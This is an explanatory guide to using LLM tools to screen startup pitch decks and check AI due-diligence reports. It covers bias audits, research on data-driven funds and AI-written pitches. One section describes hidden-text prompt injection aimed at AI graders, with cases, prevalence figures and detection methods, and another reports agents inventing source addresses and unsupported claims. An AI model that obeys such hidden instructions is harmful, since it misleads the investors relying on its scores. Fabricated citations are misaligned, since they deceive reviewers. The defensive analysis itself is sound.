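Alternatively, the fund can set a low cut-off and automatically reject only the startups below it. In the table, rejecting the bottom 600 saves 100 hours and loses 2 of the 20 successes. This works only if the tool can tell bad startups from mediocre ones, which is different from spotting the best. DealsFlow, for example, barely separated write-offs from companies that had only lost value. A tool might do better on raw applications, but a buyer should check the bottom of the ranking separately. The law may also limit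 automatic rejection, which the later section on making the decision discusses.

Or a person can read every deck briefly, but they may be no better than the tool. If someone spends 167 hours reading all 1,000 decks and shortlists 100 that include 10 of the 20 successes, they have done slightly worse than the tool did. Tired readers may also treat founders differently by gender or ethnicity, so they aren't a neutral check on the tool. In *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, Zhang (2020) asked US investors to evaluate a series of startup profiles and found that their interest in investing in female founders fell significantly as they became fatigued. So did their ratings of the quality of both female and Asian founders.

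If a fund receives many more applications than it has time to read, the low cut-off is probably the best of the three, as long as someone regularly reads a sample of the applications that score below it.

### What a sample of rejections can catch

Such a sample is an unreliable way to find missed winners. In the example, a reviewer who draws 100 of the 900 rejections at random has about a 39% chance of missing all 8 successes. They would have to read about 280 rejections to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

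A reviewer also wouldn't recognize one of the 8 eventual successes from its application. At that point it is a deck from a young company that the tool scored low, quite possibly because it looked weak. A reviewer who reads 100 rejections and agrees with every one has therefore learned very little about the tool's recall.

A reviewer can recognise errors of fact or procedure at the time of review. The tool may have read annual revenue as monthly revenue, or scored a deck as empty because the text was inside images. A filter meant to remove companies outside the fund's region may also remove companies that have moved into it. A scoring rule may give zero for a missing LinkedIn profile when the fund's partners would consider the profile optional. These errors tend to repeat, so finding one often leads to other startups that the tool rejected for the same reason.

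A sample usually catches errors like these if they are fairly common. If the tool misread 45 of the 900 rejected decks, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. But if the reviewer finds no misread decks in the 100, there could still be about 25 among the 900.

If a fund checks rejected startups only at random, reviewers spend most of their time on ones that were never close to passing. With time to read 100 decks, the fund could choose 50 at random, 30 from just below the cut-off and 20 unusual cases. It should estimate error rates from the random 50 alone, since the reviewer chose the others for being untypical. That estimate is less precise than one from 100 random decks, and even if the reviewer finds no misread decks in the random 50, there could still be about 50 among all the rejections.

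A small scoring error could change the result for the 30 startups taken from just below the cut-off. In the table, 3 of the 8 missed successes rank between 101st and 200th, so a sample of 30 from that range would contain about one success on average. If the 30 were drawn from all the rejections, only about one sample in four would contain a success. Before reading the 30, the reviewer can have the tool score each one several more times. If a startup passes on two runs out of five, its rejection was mostly luck.

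The 20 unusual cases could be startups with a lot of missing data, startups whose scores vary widely between runs, and startups unlike any the fund has backed. Startups whose founders have almost no public footprint also belong in this group, for the reason DealsFlow's developers give.

If the fund knows enough about its applicants, it can check for excluded groups without reading any decks. Suppose 850 applications come from large startup hubs and 150 from elsewhere, and the tool passes 94 of the 850 (11%) and 6 of the 150 (4%). By chance alone, so few startups from outside the hubs would pass less than 1% of the time. The gap doesn't prove that the tool is unfair or wrong, because the two groups may really differ, but it gives the reviewer a reason to read the rejected applications from outside the hubs next.

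### Bonelli's study of data-driven funds

A tool can read every pitch deck correctly and still miss unusual startups, because it learned what success looks like from existing companies. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) looked for this effect in venture firms that had adopted machine learning and similar data technologies to screen startups.

Bonelli measured how closely the text of each startup's business description resembled those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry. He calls this backward-similarity. A startup with a low value is more likely to be doing something new.

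After adopting the technology, firms moved their investments towards backward-similar startups and became better at picking the ones that survived and raised more money. They also became less likely to back breakthroughs, which Bonelli defines in *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (HEC Paris, 2025) as startups that go public or obtain highly cited patents.

Firms that adopt data tools may differ from other firms in many ways, so a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show that the tools caused the shift towards familiar businesses. Bonelli therefore used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. It made software and web businesses much cheaper to start, so investors in those industries, unlike investors in others, suddenly had more candidates to screen and more reason to automate. If the firms that automated for this reason also shifted towards familiar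 businesses, automation is a plausible cause.

This reasoning requires that Amazon's service changed investors' choices only by encouraging them to automate. That is open to doubt, because cheap computing also changed the kinds of companies people started, and an industry full of cheap web startups may contain many that resemble one another. The results also don't show that the firms made a bad trade-off. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, considers a fund whose success rate rises from 7% to 8%. The fund's average win could then shrink by an eighth before its total return fell. A fund might reasonably accept fewer breakthroughs in exchange for fewer failures. The harm to society could be larger, and Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, asks whether founders might respond by starting more companies that resemble old ones.

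### Rival explanations for the missing breakthroughs

Bissoto argues that the loss of breakthroughs comes from how investors use the algorithms, which can themselves find big winners. He trained several on US financing rounds recorded in Crunchbase and tested whether they could predict which startups would go public. In about 7% of the 34,902 rounds in his main sample, the startup later did. In early rounds, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was nearly four times as precise as random selection or a logistic regression. Following its picks would also have put 55% more money into startups that succeeded than choosing the same number at random.

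But random choice is a low bar, since no fund claims to invest that way. Bissoto's evidence on actual investors comes from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which he treats as unusually skilled in AI. After 2016, their presence in the financing rounds of startups that later went public rose from 1.2% to about 6.25%. Their money or fame could have attracted good startups without an algorithm. Bissoto also found that these companies tended not to invest in new sectors, which fits Bonelli's result. A company can go public with a fairly familiar business, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

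The outcome that funds choose to predict may partly explain this. A fund that trains its tool on an outcome that is easy to predict, such as raising the next round, and then sets a strict cut-off will select safe companies, even if the same data could support a better search for outliers.

More encouragingly, ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* describes a finding by Melissa Crumling, a finance researcher at Drexel University, that data-driven venture firms went on to make about 20% more investments per year outside their usual regions and industries, without investing more overall. She counted a firm as data-driven from the year it hired its first data scientist or similar employee. The shift was strongest towards first-time founders, founders who had not attended elite universities, and regions with little venture capital. To check that she wasn't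 just measuring growth, Crumling compared these firms with firms that had hired a new general partner in the same year, and the difference remained.

Among startups that survived their early rounds, those outside the data-driven firms' usual territory were more likely to go public or sell for a high price than those inside it. Because this comparison leaves out startups that failed early, a fund cannot use it to predict how a new investment in unfamiliar territory will do on average. Crumling found that startups outside the usual territory were no more likely than the others to raise early follow-on money.

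Crumling and Bonelli can both be right. A payroll-software company in Ohio with a first-time founder is outside a Californian fund's network, but its business may closely resemble fifty earlier ones. Data tools could help the fund find that company while making the fund less likely to back one with no obvious predecessor. According to Venture Capital Archive's *The Future of Venture Capital?*, research by Abhishek Bhatia and Gary Dushnitsky found that data-driven US firms give more funding to underrepresented founders than traditional firms do, which is consistent with Crumling's finding on founders. Neither finding shows that a tool is good at recognising unfamiliar ideas.

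It is also unclear how far Bonelli's result applies to LLMs, because his study dates from 2022 and concerns statistical models. The effect may be similar if a partner wrote the LLM's grading criteria with past winners in mind. A fund can easily test for this with Bonelli's measure, by comparing each applicant's business description with those of companies it has already funded and checking whether the tool passes the more similar applicants more often. The rejected applicants least similar to those companies are good candidates for the 20 unusual cases in the sample.

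### Whether LLMs score founders differently

The most direct test of bias is to change only the founder's name. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, collected 26,000 evaluations from OpenAI's GPT models, using identical startup pitches with founder names that suggested different genders and races. The models did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. They avoided ranking these founders last, but the founders were no more likely to win.

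If a fund's cut-off lets only the top 100 of 1,000 startups reach a human, a founder who moves from 990th to 850th is still rejected. But the higher score can raise the average for the founder's group and make the tool's treatment of that group look more favorable in a fairness report. A reviewer should therefore compare how often each group passes the cut-off and treat average scores as secondary.

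The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school reports recent tests that are less direct. Researchers gave ChatGPT texts full of stereotypically masculine or feminine traits, then asked it to judge a business proposal from a founder of unstated gender. They found little sign of stereotyping and a slight preference for feminine traits. The tests measure whether earlier text in a conversation affects a judgment, which matters if a fund feeds many decks into one long chat, but they don't show how ChatGPT treats a woman's pitch.

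Outside startup investing, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten LLMs on moral dilemmas and found that gender bias was common and differed widely between models. It also cites a 2025 evaluation of 12 LLMs that found a consistent tendency to favour women over men. Judging moral dilemmas is very different from judging pitch decks, but the variation is a good reason for a fund to test the exact model it uses rather than rely on results for another.

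School and location are harder to test, because they can carry real information. *VCBench* showed that GPT-4o picked founders more precisely when it could see where they had studied and worked, though it may partly have been recognising famous people. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a candidate's credentials fixed and changes the institution and the name. Its settings include business loans but not equity investment. Its first experiment compares the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with universities in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, so prestige and country change together. To find out which of them affects a score, a reviewer would also need to compare a famous and a lesser-known university in the same country.

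*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) does that for startup founders, with university pairs such as Harvard and the University of Utah, or Oxford and the University of Sussex. The Chinese pair, Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, is a weak contrast because Harbin belongs to China's league of elite universities. The paper also uses 36 founder names, three female and three male for each of six origin groups. The researchers did not check with human raters whether the names suggested the intended gender and origin.

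A fund can run a small version of this test on its own tool in a day. It takes 50 decks that scored close to the cut-off, since a deck that scores 95 or 20 will stay on the same side whatever name is on it. It then makes copies that differ only in the founder's name or university, scores each copy five times and counts how often the change moves a startup across the cut-off. The fund should repeat the test after every model update. A provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and *Auditing a Moving Target* refers in its subtitle to the "expiry" of fairness audits.

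### How human investors compare

If a tool is biased, the fund's partners may be more biased, or biased in a different direction. There is more evidence on human investors than on LLMs, and it goes back further, but it is mixed. Zhang cites a study of companies founded around the late 1990s, in which ventures led by women were 63% less likely to obtain outside funding but just as likely to go public or be acquired. However, Zhang also describes an experiment in which US venture capitalists replied more often to made-up pitch emails when the senders had female and Asian names.

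Zhang's own two experiments suggest why. In one, investors rated profiles they knew were invented, but had an incentive to be honest because an algorithm would use their ratings to match them with real startups. They favoured female, Asian and older founders when they were unlikely to contact the startup, but preferred male, white and younger founders when they were seriously interested. In the other experiment, Zhang emailed invented pitches to more than 17,000 investors worldwide. They opened emails from women about 1% more often, and from April 2020 they spent 10% more time on emails from people with Asian names. Opening an email commits an investor to nothing, so this fits the pattern of favourable treatment when little is at stake.

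This closely resembles the GPT result, in which minority founders were kept out of last place but did not get more wins. The settings are too different to conclude that the causes are the same. But in both cases, a reviewer who looked only at the early, low-stakes part of the process would have missed what happens near the top, where startups get funded.

Human bias also depends on who is investing. Hellmann and colleagues cite research in which male investors' preference for male founders accounted for a significant part of the gender gap in venture funding. NL4WorldBank's *Pitching to the choir* (2026) notes that investors tend to trust women more in female-dominated industries and men more in male-dominated ones. One tool applied to every startup would at least not vary by partner. However, a founder rejected by one biased partner can try another partner or fund, which may not help a founder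 whom a popular model scores low, because every fund may use the same model.

### Testing the remedies

Some firms in the Oxford interviews give less weight to elite schools and also hide fields such as gender from their models. The interviews don't show whether either remedy works, so a fund that adopts one should test it like any other change to the tool.

Hiding a field often leaves clues to the same information elsewhere in the application. A deck without a founder's name may still mention a women's network or a national scholarship. The reviewer can ask the LLM to guess the hidden attribute from what is left. If it guesses gender correctly for 85 of 100 founders in a balanced sample, hiding the name has done little to conceal gender.

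Analysts' old comments need hiding too. In further experiments, *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* gave GPT a pitch and a second opinion that imitated human bias. GPT corrected for the bias more readily when the opinion referred openly to the founder's identity than when it sounded like neutral business criticism, but the corrections were small even when the reference was open. A note saying that a founder "may struggle to win over enterprise customers" could therefore carry an analyst's prejudice into the score even after the founder's name is removed.

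A fund can also test the effect of hiding information from human readers. Zhou, Tian and Thakur (2025), in *The Impact of Founder Gender and Gender Anonymity on Online Fundraising*, analysed a field experiment in which a platform randomly assigned experienced investors to see or not see a founder's gender. The experiment produced 159 matched pairs of investors and founders. With about 80 pairs in each group, a fund using the same design will reliably detect only a large effect, around 20 percentage points for a yes-or-no decision, so it should plan for more pairs.

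Reducing the weight of prestige can reverse a decision. Suppose prestige makes up 30% of a score, everything else makes up 70%, and the cut-off is 70 points. A founder with 95 for prestige and 65 for the rest scores 74 and passes. Another with 30 for prestige and 80 for the rest scores 65 and fails. If the fund cuts the weight of prestige to 10%, the first founder scores 68 and fails, while the second scores 75 and passes. A backtest can show which weighting would have picked more successful startups.

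With an LLM, however, changing the weight may not be enough, because seeing "Stanford" in the input may also raise its scores for vision or market. The fund can test for this by changing only the school and checking whether the other scores change. If they do, the fund can have the LLM grade those categories from a copy with the school removed.

No study appears to have tested separate cut-offs or reserved quotas in venture screening, so a fund has to evaluate them using its own numbers. In the earlier example, the tool passed 94 startups from the hubs and 6 from elsewhere. Passing the top 10% of each group instead would give 85 and 15, replacing nine hub startups with nine from elsewhere. The fund gains if the nine it adds are more likely to succeed than the nine it drops. That could well be true if the tool scores startups outside the hubs low because it has less data on them, but it is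 less likely if the tool has good data on both groups. The fund could use the same method for different sectors or company stages, where a score of 70 may mean different things. Separate cut-offs by gender or ethnicity also raise legal questions.

A reserved quota gives some places to startups that a person picks from the rejections. Say the fund reserves 10 of its 100 places for these picks and drops the 10 lowest-ranked startups that the tool selected. If each of those 10 had about a 5% chance of success, the fund loses about 0.5 successes on average. Ten rejections chosen at random would produce about 0.09. To make up the loss, the person has to pick rejected startups that average a 5% chance of success, between five and six times the 0.9% average for all rejections.

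A few people may be able to do that. Vismara and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm earned better returns than the average business angel, but highly experienced angels did better than both the algorithm and their less experienced peers. This is a reason to have the fund's most experienced investors make the picks, although they also have the least time. For a first reading, the fund doesn't have to drop any startups to make room for the human picks. Reading 110 startups instead of 100 takes an extra 100 minutes. The fund can also mark the ten human picks in its records and compare them a few years later with the ten startups that only just passed on score.

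## Handling pitches written by AI or written to please it

A ranking tool that grades pitch decks works mainly from text the founder supplied, which an LLM may now have written or improved. Such help makes weak pitches look better. Whether it also makes good founders harder to find depends on which founders it helps most.

### Why a good pitch used to be informative

Economists call a pitch a signal because investors use it to judge something they can't see directly, such as how well a founder knows an industry. A signal is informative only if some people find it harder to produce than others. Suppose someone who has run shops for ten years can write a retail pitch that investors rate 8 out of 10, while a newcomer who works just as hard manages a 5. Investors can then use the pitches to judge which founder knows retail better.

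If an LLM adds one point to both pitches, the gap stays the same and investors lose no information. If it adds three points to the newcomer's pitch and none to the shopkeeper's, both get an 8 and the pitches no longer help investors tell the two apart. But the shopkeeper may have a better idea of what to ask the LLM for. If she gains two points and the newcomer gains none, the gap grows to five points and the pitches become more informative.

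*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) turns this reasoning into a model in which the quality of a pitch is the sum of the founder's effort, their expertise, their boost from AI and random noise. All founders in the model end up making the same effort, so only the other three make pitches differ. In the paper's example, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the pitch explains half of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share falls to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost only adds noise. The share rises to two thirds if experts tend to get bigger boosts, with a correlation of about 0.7.

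### An experiment with ChatGPT

In spring and summer 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. About half were in a startup experiment and the rest in a parallel one on hiring. In the startup experiment, the writers had experience in either retail or education, but not both. Each wrote two pitches, one for a new business in each industry, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite them. People with experience investing in the industry judged eight pitches each. They estimated the chance that the writer had worked in that industry, and the researchers could check whether the writer had.

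The two experiments gave similar results, so the researchers combined them. They report that ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate, but the evaluators mostly became less sure rather than more wrong. The 4% comes from a measure of their uncertainty, and the 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error (the squared gap between the estimate and the truth), which is most sensitive to changes among the smallest errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, a difference that could easily be chance. With ChatGPT, the share of pitches that evaluators judged confidently and correctly fell from 22% to 19%, and the share they judged confidently but wrongly fell from 17% to 16%.

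The pitches were a weak signal of industry experience even before ChatGPT. Across all the pitches, evaluators put the chance that the writer had industry experience above 60% for 36% of pitches by writers who had it and 32% of pitches by newcomers. Answering 50% every time would have given a lower average squared error than the evaluators' estimates did.

The effect also depended on where the writers came from. Among those from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped newcomers more than experts, and the evaluators' errors on the logarithmic measure rose by about 19%. Among writers from other countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about 16%. This improvement was clear on only one of the two measures of accuracy. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the industry's English terms even if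 their general English is weak, so they can guide ChatGPT better than a newcomer.

Industry experience isn't the same as startup success, and nobody in the experiment was investing their own money. Cowgill and colleagues cite two working papers that found similar results on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring freelancers, where real money is at stake. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes a researcher who worked on one of them, who says employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. These employers have little to go on besides the bid and the text, much like a fund making its first cut.

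### Penalising founders for using AI

Investors complain that pitches have become alike. Stanislavova (2026), in *AI Pitch Decks*, describes venture capitalists as drowning in a "sea of sameness". PitchBook's Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, reports that investors now screen founders by how they use AI in emails and decks. Investors differ on what they want to see. In Thomvest's *AI on Both Sides of the Table*, Navin Chaddha of the venture firm Mayfield treats a founder who doesn't use AI as a warning sign. A venture investor writing for Fast Company Middle East tells founders that a deck built with AI sounds exactly like everyone else's. She also admits that investors flip through a deck in 20 seconds and nearly always pass, which gives founders some reason not to write each one by hand.

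Spotting AI text may not help much. Cowgill and colleagues told their evaluators which pitches had been written with ChatGPT's help, and the evaluators took this into account. They rated those pitches slightly higher, but their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT. They still found it harder to tell which of the writers who used ChatGPT were experts. A fund that could detect AI text perfectly would have roughly the same difficulty. If it also marked founders down for using AI, it could lose the extra information that ChatGPT seems to provide about founders from non-English-speaking countries.

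The evaluators in these experiments were people, and polish may affect a ranking tool's scores more or less than it affected theirs. ChatGPT raised the average pitch from an end-of-high-school reading level to an end-of-university one, but the evaluators' average rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. A tool that gives higher scores for sophisticated language could raise the scores of these pitches much more than people would.

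A fund can measure how much writing style affects its tool's scores in the same way as it tests for bias by name. It takes 30 old decks that scored close to the cut-off and has an LLM write three new versions of each, one more confident, one longer and one in plain short sentences. A person then checks that all three contain the same facts as the original. If the confident or long versions pass the cut-off more often than the plain ones, their style is raising their scores. The fund should repeat the test with rewrites from a second LLM, in case the tool gives higher scores to text from the model it is built on.

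### Editing, tailoring and hidden text

A founder does nothing wrong by asking an LLM to fix the grammar in a true account of her company, but the LLM may change more than she intended. For instance, the education pitches written with ChatGPT's help mentioned specialised training significantly less often than those written without it. If a deck leaves out something important, the reviewer should ask the founder about it before assuming she never thought of it.

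Other founders tailor their pitches to the software. The research firm Gartner sells advice on this, and its *AI Gatekeepers Will Make or Break Tech CEO Invest Pitch Opportunities* (2025) calls building a deck that passes AI review a critical skill for technology chief executives. A guest column in Drug Discovery Online (2026) warns life-science founders that LLMs skip companies that share their story only under confidentiality agreements. Some of this tailoring also helps the investor, because software makes fewer scoring errors on a deck it can read.

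Writing a pitch to please an AI tool becomes a problem when founders use the expected words without evidence to support them. Founders have good reason to claim that their product uses AI, for example. Walker (2026) reports in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It* that half of the money invested in software startups in 2025 went to AI companies, according to data from Carta, which keeps shareholder records for startups. If a tool gives points for the phrase "proprietary data", founders will soon fill their decks with it, and the points will do little to show which startups have such data.

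Hidden text is different because it is meant to deceive. It consists of words that software reads but a person looking at the page cannot see. Some of it instructs the model to give a favourable verdict, which security researchers call prompt injection. There appears to be no published case involving a pitch deck, although funds rarely publish the decks they receive, so a case could easily go unreported. The known cases come from comparable settings:

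- **Academic papers.** Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, relays a news investigation that found hidden instructions in 17 papers, including demands for a positive review.
- **Theses and websites.** *PhantomLint* (2025) describes finding hidden prompts in theses, a book chapter and personal homepages, as well as in CVs.
- **A court filing.** Thomson Reuters describes a Connecticut lawsuit in which a man representing himself hid instructions to AI systems in a document. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, the court sanctioned him.
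- **A financial-industry report.** Turrin, in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits*, says he found hidden text meant to influence summaries of a report on banking. This is the closest case to investing, but it rests on one writer's account.

Only hiring has good figures on how common hidden text meant to influence AI screening is. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) checked 196,682 résumés supplied by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found such text in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was only professional content, such as lists of skills. About one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction to the model. If founders behaved like job applicants, a fund with 1,000 applications a year would receive about ten decks with hidden text, and often none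 with an instruction.

The share of résumés with hidden text fell in both datasets of the study that Duke University announced in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, although the announcement claimed that the trend is accelerating quickly. In the larger dataset, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% that year, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. In the other, the estimated number of such résumés kept growing despite the falling share because more people applied.

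### Comparing the page with what the tool read

Mintz (2026), a law firm writing about hiring, calls human review the most important safeguard against manipulation. But a person who reads only the visible deck cannot find hidden text. The reviewer also needs the text the tool extracted from the file, and should ask the vendor to store it.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of automating the comparison. One uses fixed rules to find text that a person would be unlikely to see, then asks an LLM whether it looks like manipulation. The other gives an AI model both the extracted text and images of the pages, and asks what text is missing from the images. The researchers estimate that 86% of the first method's flags and 93% of the second's were correct. They also checked by hand 100 résumés that both methods had flagged, and all of them contained hidden text.

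The researchers also checked 100 résumés that both methods had passed and found no missed cases. That sample is too small to rule out that up to 3% of all 61,151 such résumés were missed cases. That would be about 1,800, more than twice as many as the methods found. General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did far worse. Two caught 5% and 7% of the known cases, because a hidden list of skills looks like any other list of skills once the résumé is converted to plain text. A third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

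Nobody appears to have tested these methods on pitch decks, where they would probably raise more false alarms. Decorative text and template leftovers caused many of the false alarms on résumés, and decks contain a lot of both. The second method also tended to time out on very long documents, especially those with tables or several columns.

A small fund can do the comparison by hand, and only for the startups that passed, since any startup whose hidden text worked will be among them. At five minutes each, 100 decks take about eight hours. Alternatively, the tool can score images of the pages instead of the extracted text, which should remove anything a person can't see.

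If the reviewer finds hidden text, the fund should rescore the visible deck and ask the founder for an explanation before rejecting the company. Turrin says the publisher of the banking report was as surprised as he was. Mintz also recommends giving AI tools only the access they need and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action. A manipulated tool does less damage if it can only produce a score than if it can also email founders or delete applications.

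### Separating the facts from the prose

Comparing the two versions doesn't help with exaggeration that everyone can see. For that, the fund can have the LLM copy the checkable claims from each deck into a table, with columns such as monthly revenue, number of paying customers and the founders' previous jobs. The tool then scores the table alone, and the reviewer looks at startups whose rank changes a lot. If a startup ranks 40th on its full deck and 400th on its table, the reviewer has to decide whether the higher rank came from the writing or from qualities that don't fit in a table, such as an original idea.

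This defence is untested against AI-written pitches. DealsFlow's cap on claims without outside evidence is a related idea, but on its own it didn't change how well the tool ranked Sapphire's investments. The table also doesn't stop a founder from inventing a revenue figure, so somebody still has to verify the most important claims.

### Asking for evidence and talking to the founder

Some evidence is hard to fake because it comes from somebody other than the founder. A fund can ask for read-only access to the company's payment account, speak to customers it picks from a full list, or request a live demonstration using data the fund supplies. A screenshot or a letter from a customer is much weaker evidence because AI tools can produce those.

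The evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for an outside check on the writer or the business idea when ChatGPT had helped with the pitch, compared with $37.27 when it hadn't. The researchers never supplied the checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checks would have improved anyone's judgment.

There is even less evidence that a conversation exposes a founder who doesn't understand their own deck. In TechRadar's *AI slop is eating the world. Trust is the first casualty*, the chief technology officer of the software company Actian claims that one follow-up question is enough, because a presenter who hasn't done the thinking starts to drift. This is plausible, but only one executive's opinion. A conversation also favours people who speak well, so a founder with weak English may come across worse on a call than in a pitch ChatGPT helped write.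 The reviewer can reduce this problem by asking every founder the same few questions about specific claims, such as how they arrived at a revenue forecast or why their last customer left, and by letting them add to their answers in writing.

Calling the founders of the 100 startups that passed takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. A founder who writes plainly and whose startup fell just below the cut-off won't get one of those calls, so the fund should also call a few founders from the near misses it already samples.

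## Checking an AI due-diligence report

A due-diligence tool can write a report on a startup in a few minutes and cite a numbered source for most of its claims. Before the fund relies on the report, someone has to check which claims are accurate. The time the tool saves depends largely on how long this check takes.

### What two analysts found in 20 reports

The most direct evidence comes from a small study by *DealsFlow*'s developers, who had also backtested the triage system on Sapphire's investments. Two analysts each assessed the same 20 new applications, ten by hand and ten starting from the tool's report. They alternated so that each application was assessed once each way.

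By hand, an application took 44.7 minutes on average. That covered reading the deck, checking Companies House, searching for the founders and competitors, and writing a summary. With the tool, it took 18.9 minutes of an analyst's time, or 58% less. Half of the remaining time went on verification and correction:

| Analyst's work with the tool | Minutes per application |
|---|---|
| Reading the report | 4.63 |
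| Verifying sources | 7.04 |
| Correcting errors | 2.41 |
| Completing the assessment | 4.77 |
| **Total** | **18.85** |

The analysts also rated all 240 sourced claims in the 20 reports. They judged that the source fully supported 202 (84%), partly supported 22 and did not support 10. The sources for the other six wouldn't open. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the analysts found nine material issues that the reports had left out.

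They made 29 corrections. Twelve toned down overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported ones, six added missing issues and three repaired citations. Two unsupported claims stayed in, and some partly supported claims probably did too, since there were 22 of them and only 12 corrections of that kind. The developers did not rate how serious the errors were.

Twenty applications is a very small sample, and the raters were the same two analysts whose work the developers timed. Both work with Sapphire, and they could see the tool's scores while they rated its claims. The study did not compare the final assessments, and nobody checked the handwritten summaries for errors, so an analyst working alone might make more or fewer mistakes than the tool.

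The two analysts gave the same first rating to 93% of the claims, but most of those were easy to rate. They agreed on the rating for only 28 of the 45 claims in which at least one of them found a problem.

Verification and correction took 9.45 of the 18.85 minutes spent on each application. A fund that skipped them would spend 9.4 minutes per application, and the tool would look nearly five times as fast as working by hand instead of 2.4 times. But the reports sent to the partners would still contain all ten unsupported claims and nine omissions. The 29 corrections took the analysts 189 minutes in total, or about six and a half minutes each, which is worthwhile if even one of them changes a decision. Buyers should ask whether a vendor's advertised time savings account for the time spent checking.

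### Following one claim to its source

Suppose a report on a company that sells booking software to dentists contains this sentence: "Annual recurring revenue reached £1.2 million in June from 120 paying clinics, up 150% in a year." It cites a trade magazine article.

The sentence makes three claims, about revenue, customers and growth, and the article might support only one of them. The reviewer should therefore separate the claims first. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes software that similarly splits a report into claim-citation pairs, fetches each source and scores each pair separately.

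Next, the reviewer opens the source. It may not exist, because LLMs can write web addresses from memory. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how AI agents found the pages they tried to read during financial research. In 27% of cases, Claude Fable 5 tried an address it had not found through a search. These addresses failed much more often than those from searches, either because the model had invented them or because the site blocked the software. A dead link doesn't prove that a claim is false, but the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported until they find the document elsewhere.

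Ordinary code can do part of this check when the source is a file in the data room (the online folder where a company puts its contracts and records for investors). *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXI, a tool developed with a German law firm for company acquisitions. LEXI's language model has to copy out the passage that supports each answer. Code then searches for that passage in the original document and highlights it. If the code can't find the passage, nothing is highlighted, and the lawyer knows that the quotation may be invented.

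The reviewer then reads enough of the source to decide whether it supports the claim. Here, the article says that 120 clinics "use" the software. Some of them may be on a free trial, so the article supports the number but not the word "paying". In the *DealsFlow* study, partly supported claims like this were about twice as common as unsupported ones. They are also easier to miss, because the source contains the right number.

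Checking a technical claim is much harder than checking whether an article mentions paying customers. For *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked important and risky claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. They knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test, but they were right on only 60.8% of the test claims. If an investment depends on a claim about battery chemistry, a brief check by one specialist may not be enough.

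A fund can use a second LLM to decide which claims a person should check first, but a person still needs to check the claims the LLM approves. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an LLM and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all the claims, the LLM accepted a claim that the researcher did not. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

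### Whether the source is independent

A magazine article cited in the report may be real and cited accurately, but the journalist probably got the numbers from the founder. In that case, the article adds no evidence beyond the pitch deck. For each important number, the reviewer should ask who first supplied it. Numbers in press releases, podcast interviews, startup databases and award announcements often come from the company. Official registers are better because false filings have legal consequences, but they too contain mostly what the company reported about itself.

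The tool's labels can be wrong about whether a score has outside support. Analysts in the *DealsFlow* study checked 48 score categories that the tool had marked as supported by a website or an official register, and for six of them no cited source provided that support. They also found outside support for seven of the 32 categories that the tool had marked as having none.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 real financial requests, distinguishes whether an agent had evidence for a claim from whether the claim is true. An agent that accurately copies a wrong number from a database has evidence for a false claim. Conversely, between 43% and 91% of the unsupported claims that a simpler audit would have flagged as invented were true, depending on the agent. A reviewer who finds an unsupported claim should therefore look for a better source before deleting it.

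For the dental company, a better source would be the account through which the clinics pay.

### Recomputing the figures

The payment account shows that the company received £100,000 in June. The tool multiplied this by 12 to get £1.2 million. Its arithmetic was correct, but £40,000 of the June money was one-off fees for setting up new clinics. Recurring revenue was £60,000 a month, or £720,000 a year. If the previous year's figure was £480,000 without set-up fees, revenue grew by 50%, not 150%.

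Large companies with audited accounts have the same problem. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test of AI agents on the work of junior financial analysts, includes a question about whether the US insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its customers. Rebates are due if an insurer spends less than 80% or 85% of its premium income on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In 2020 Centene spent 86.2%. An agent that used the wrong definition and divided by premium and service revenue together would get 83.1%, which is below the stricter limit, even though all its numbers came from Centene's filings.

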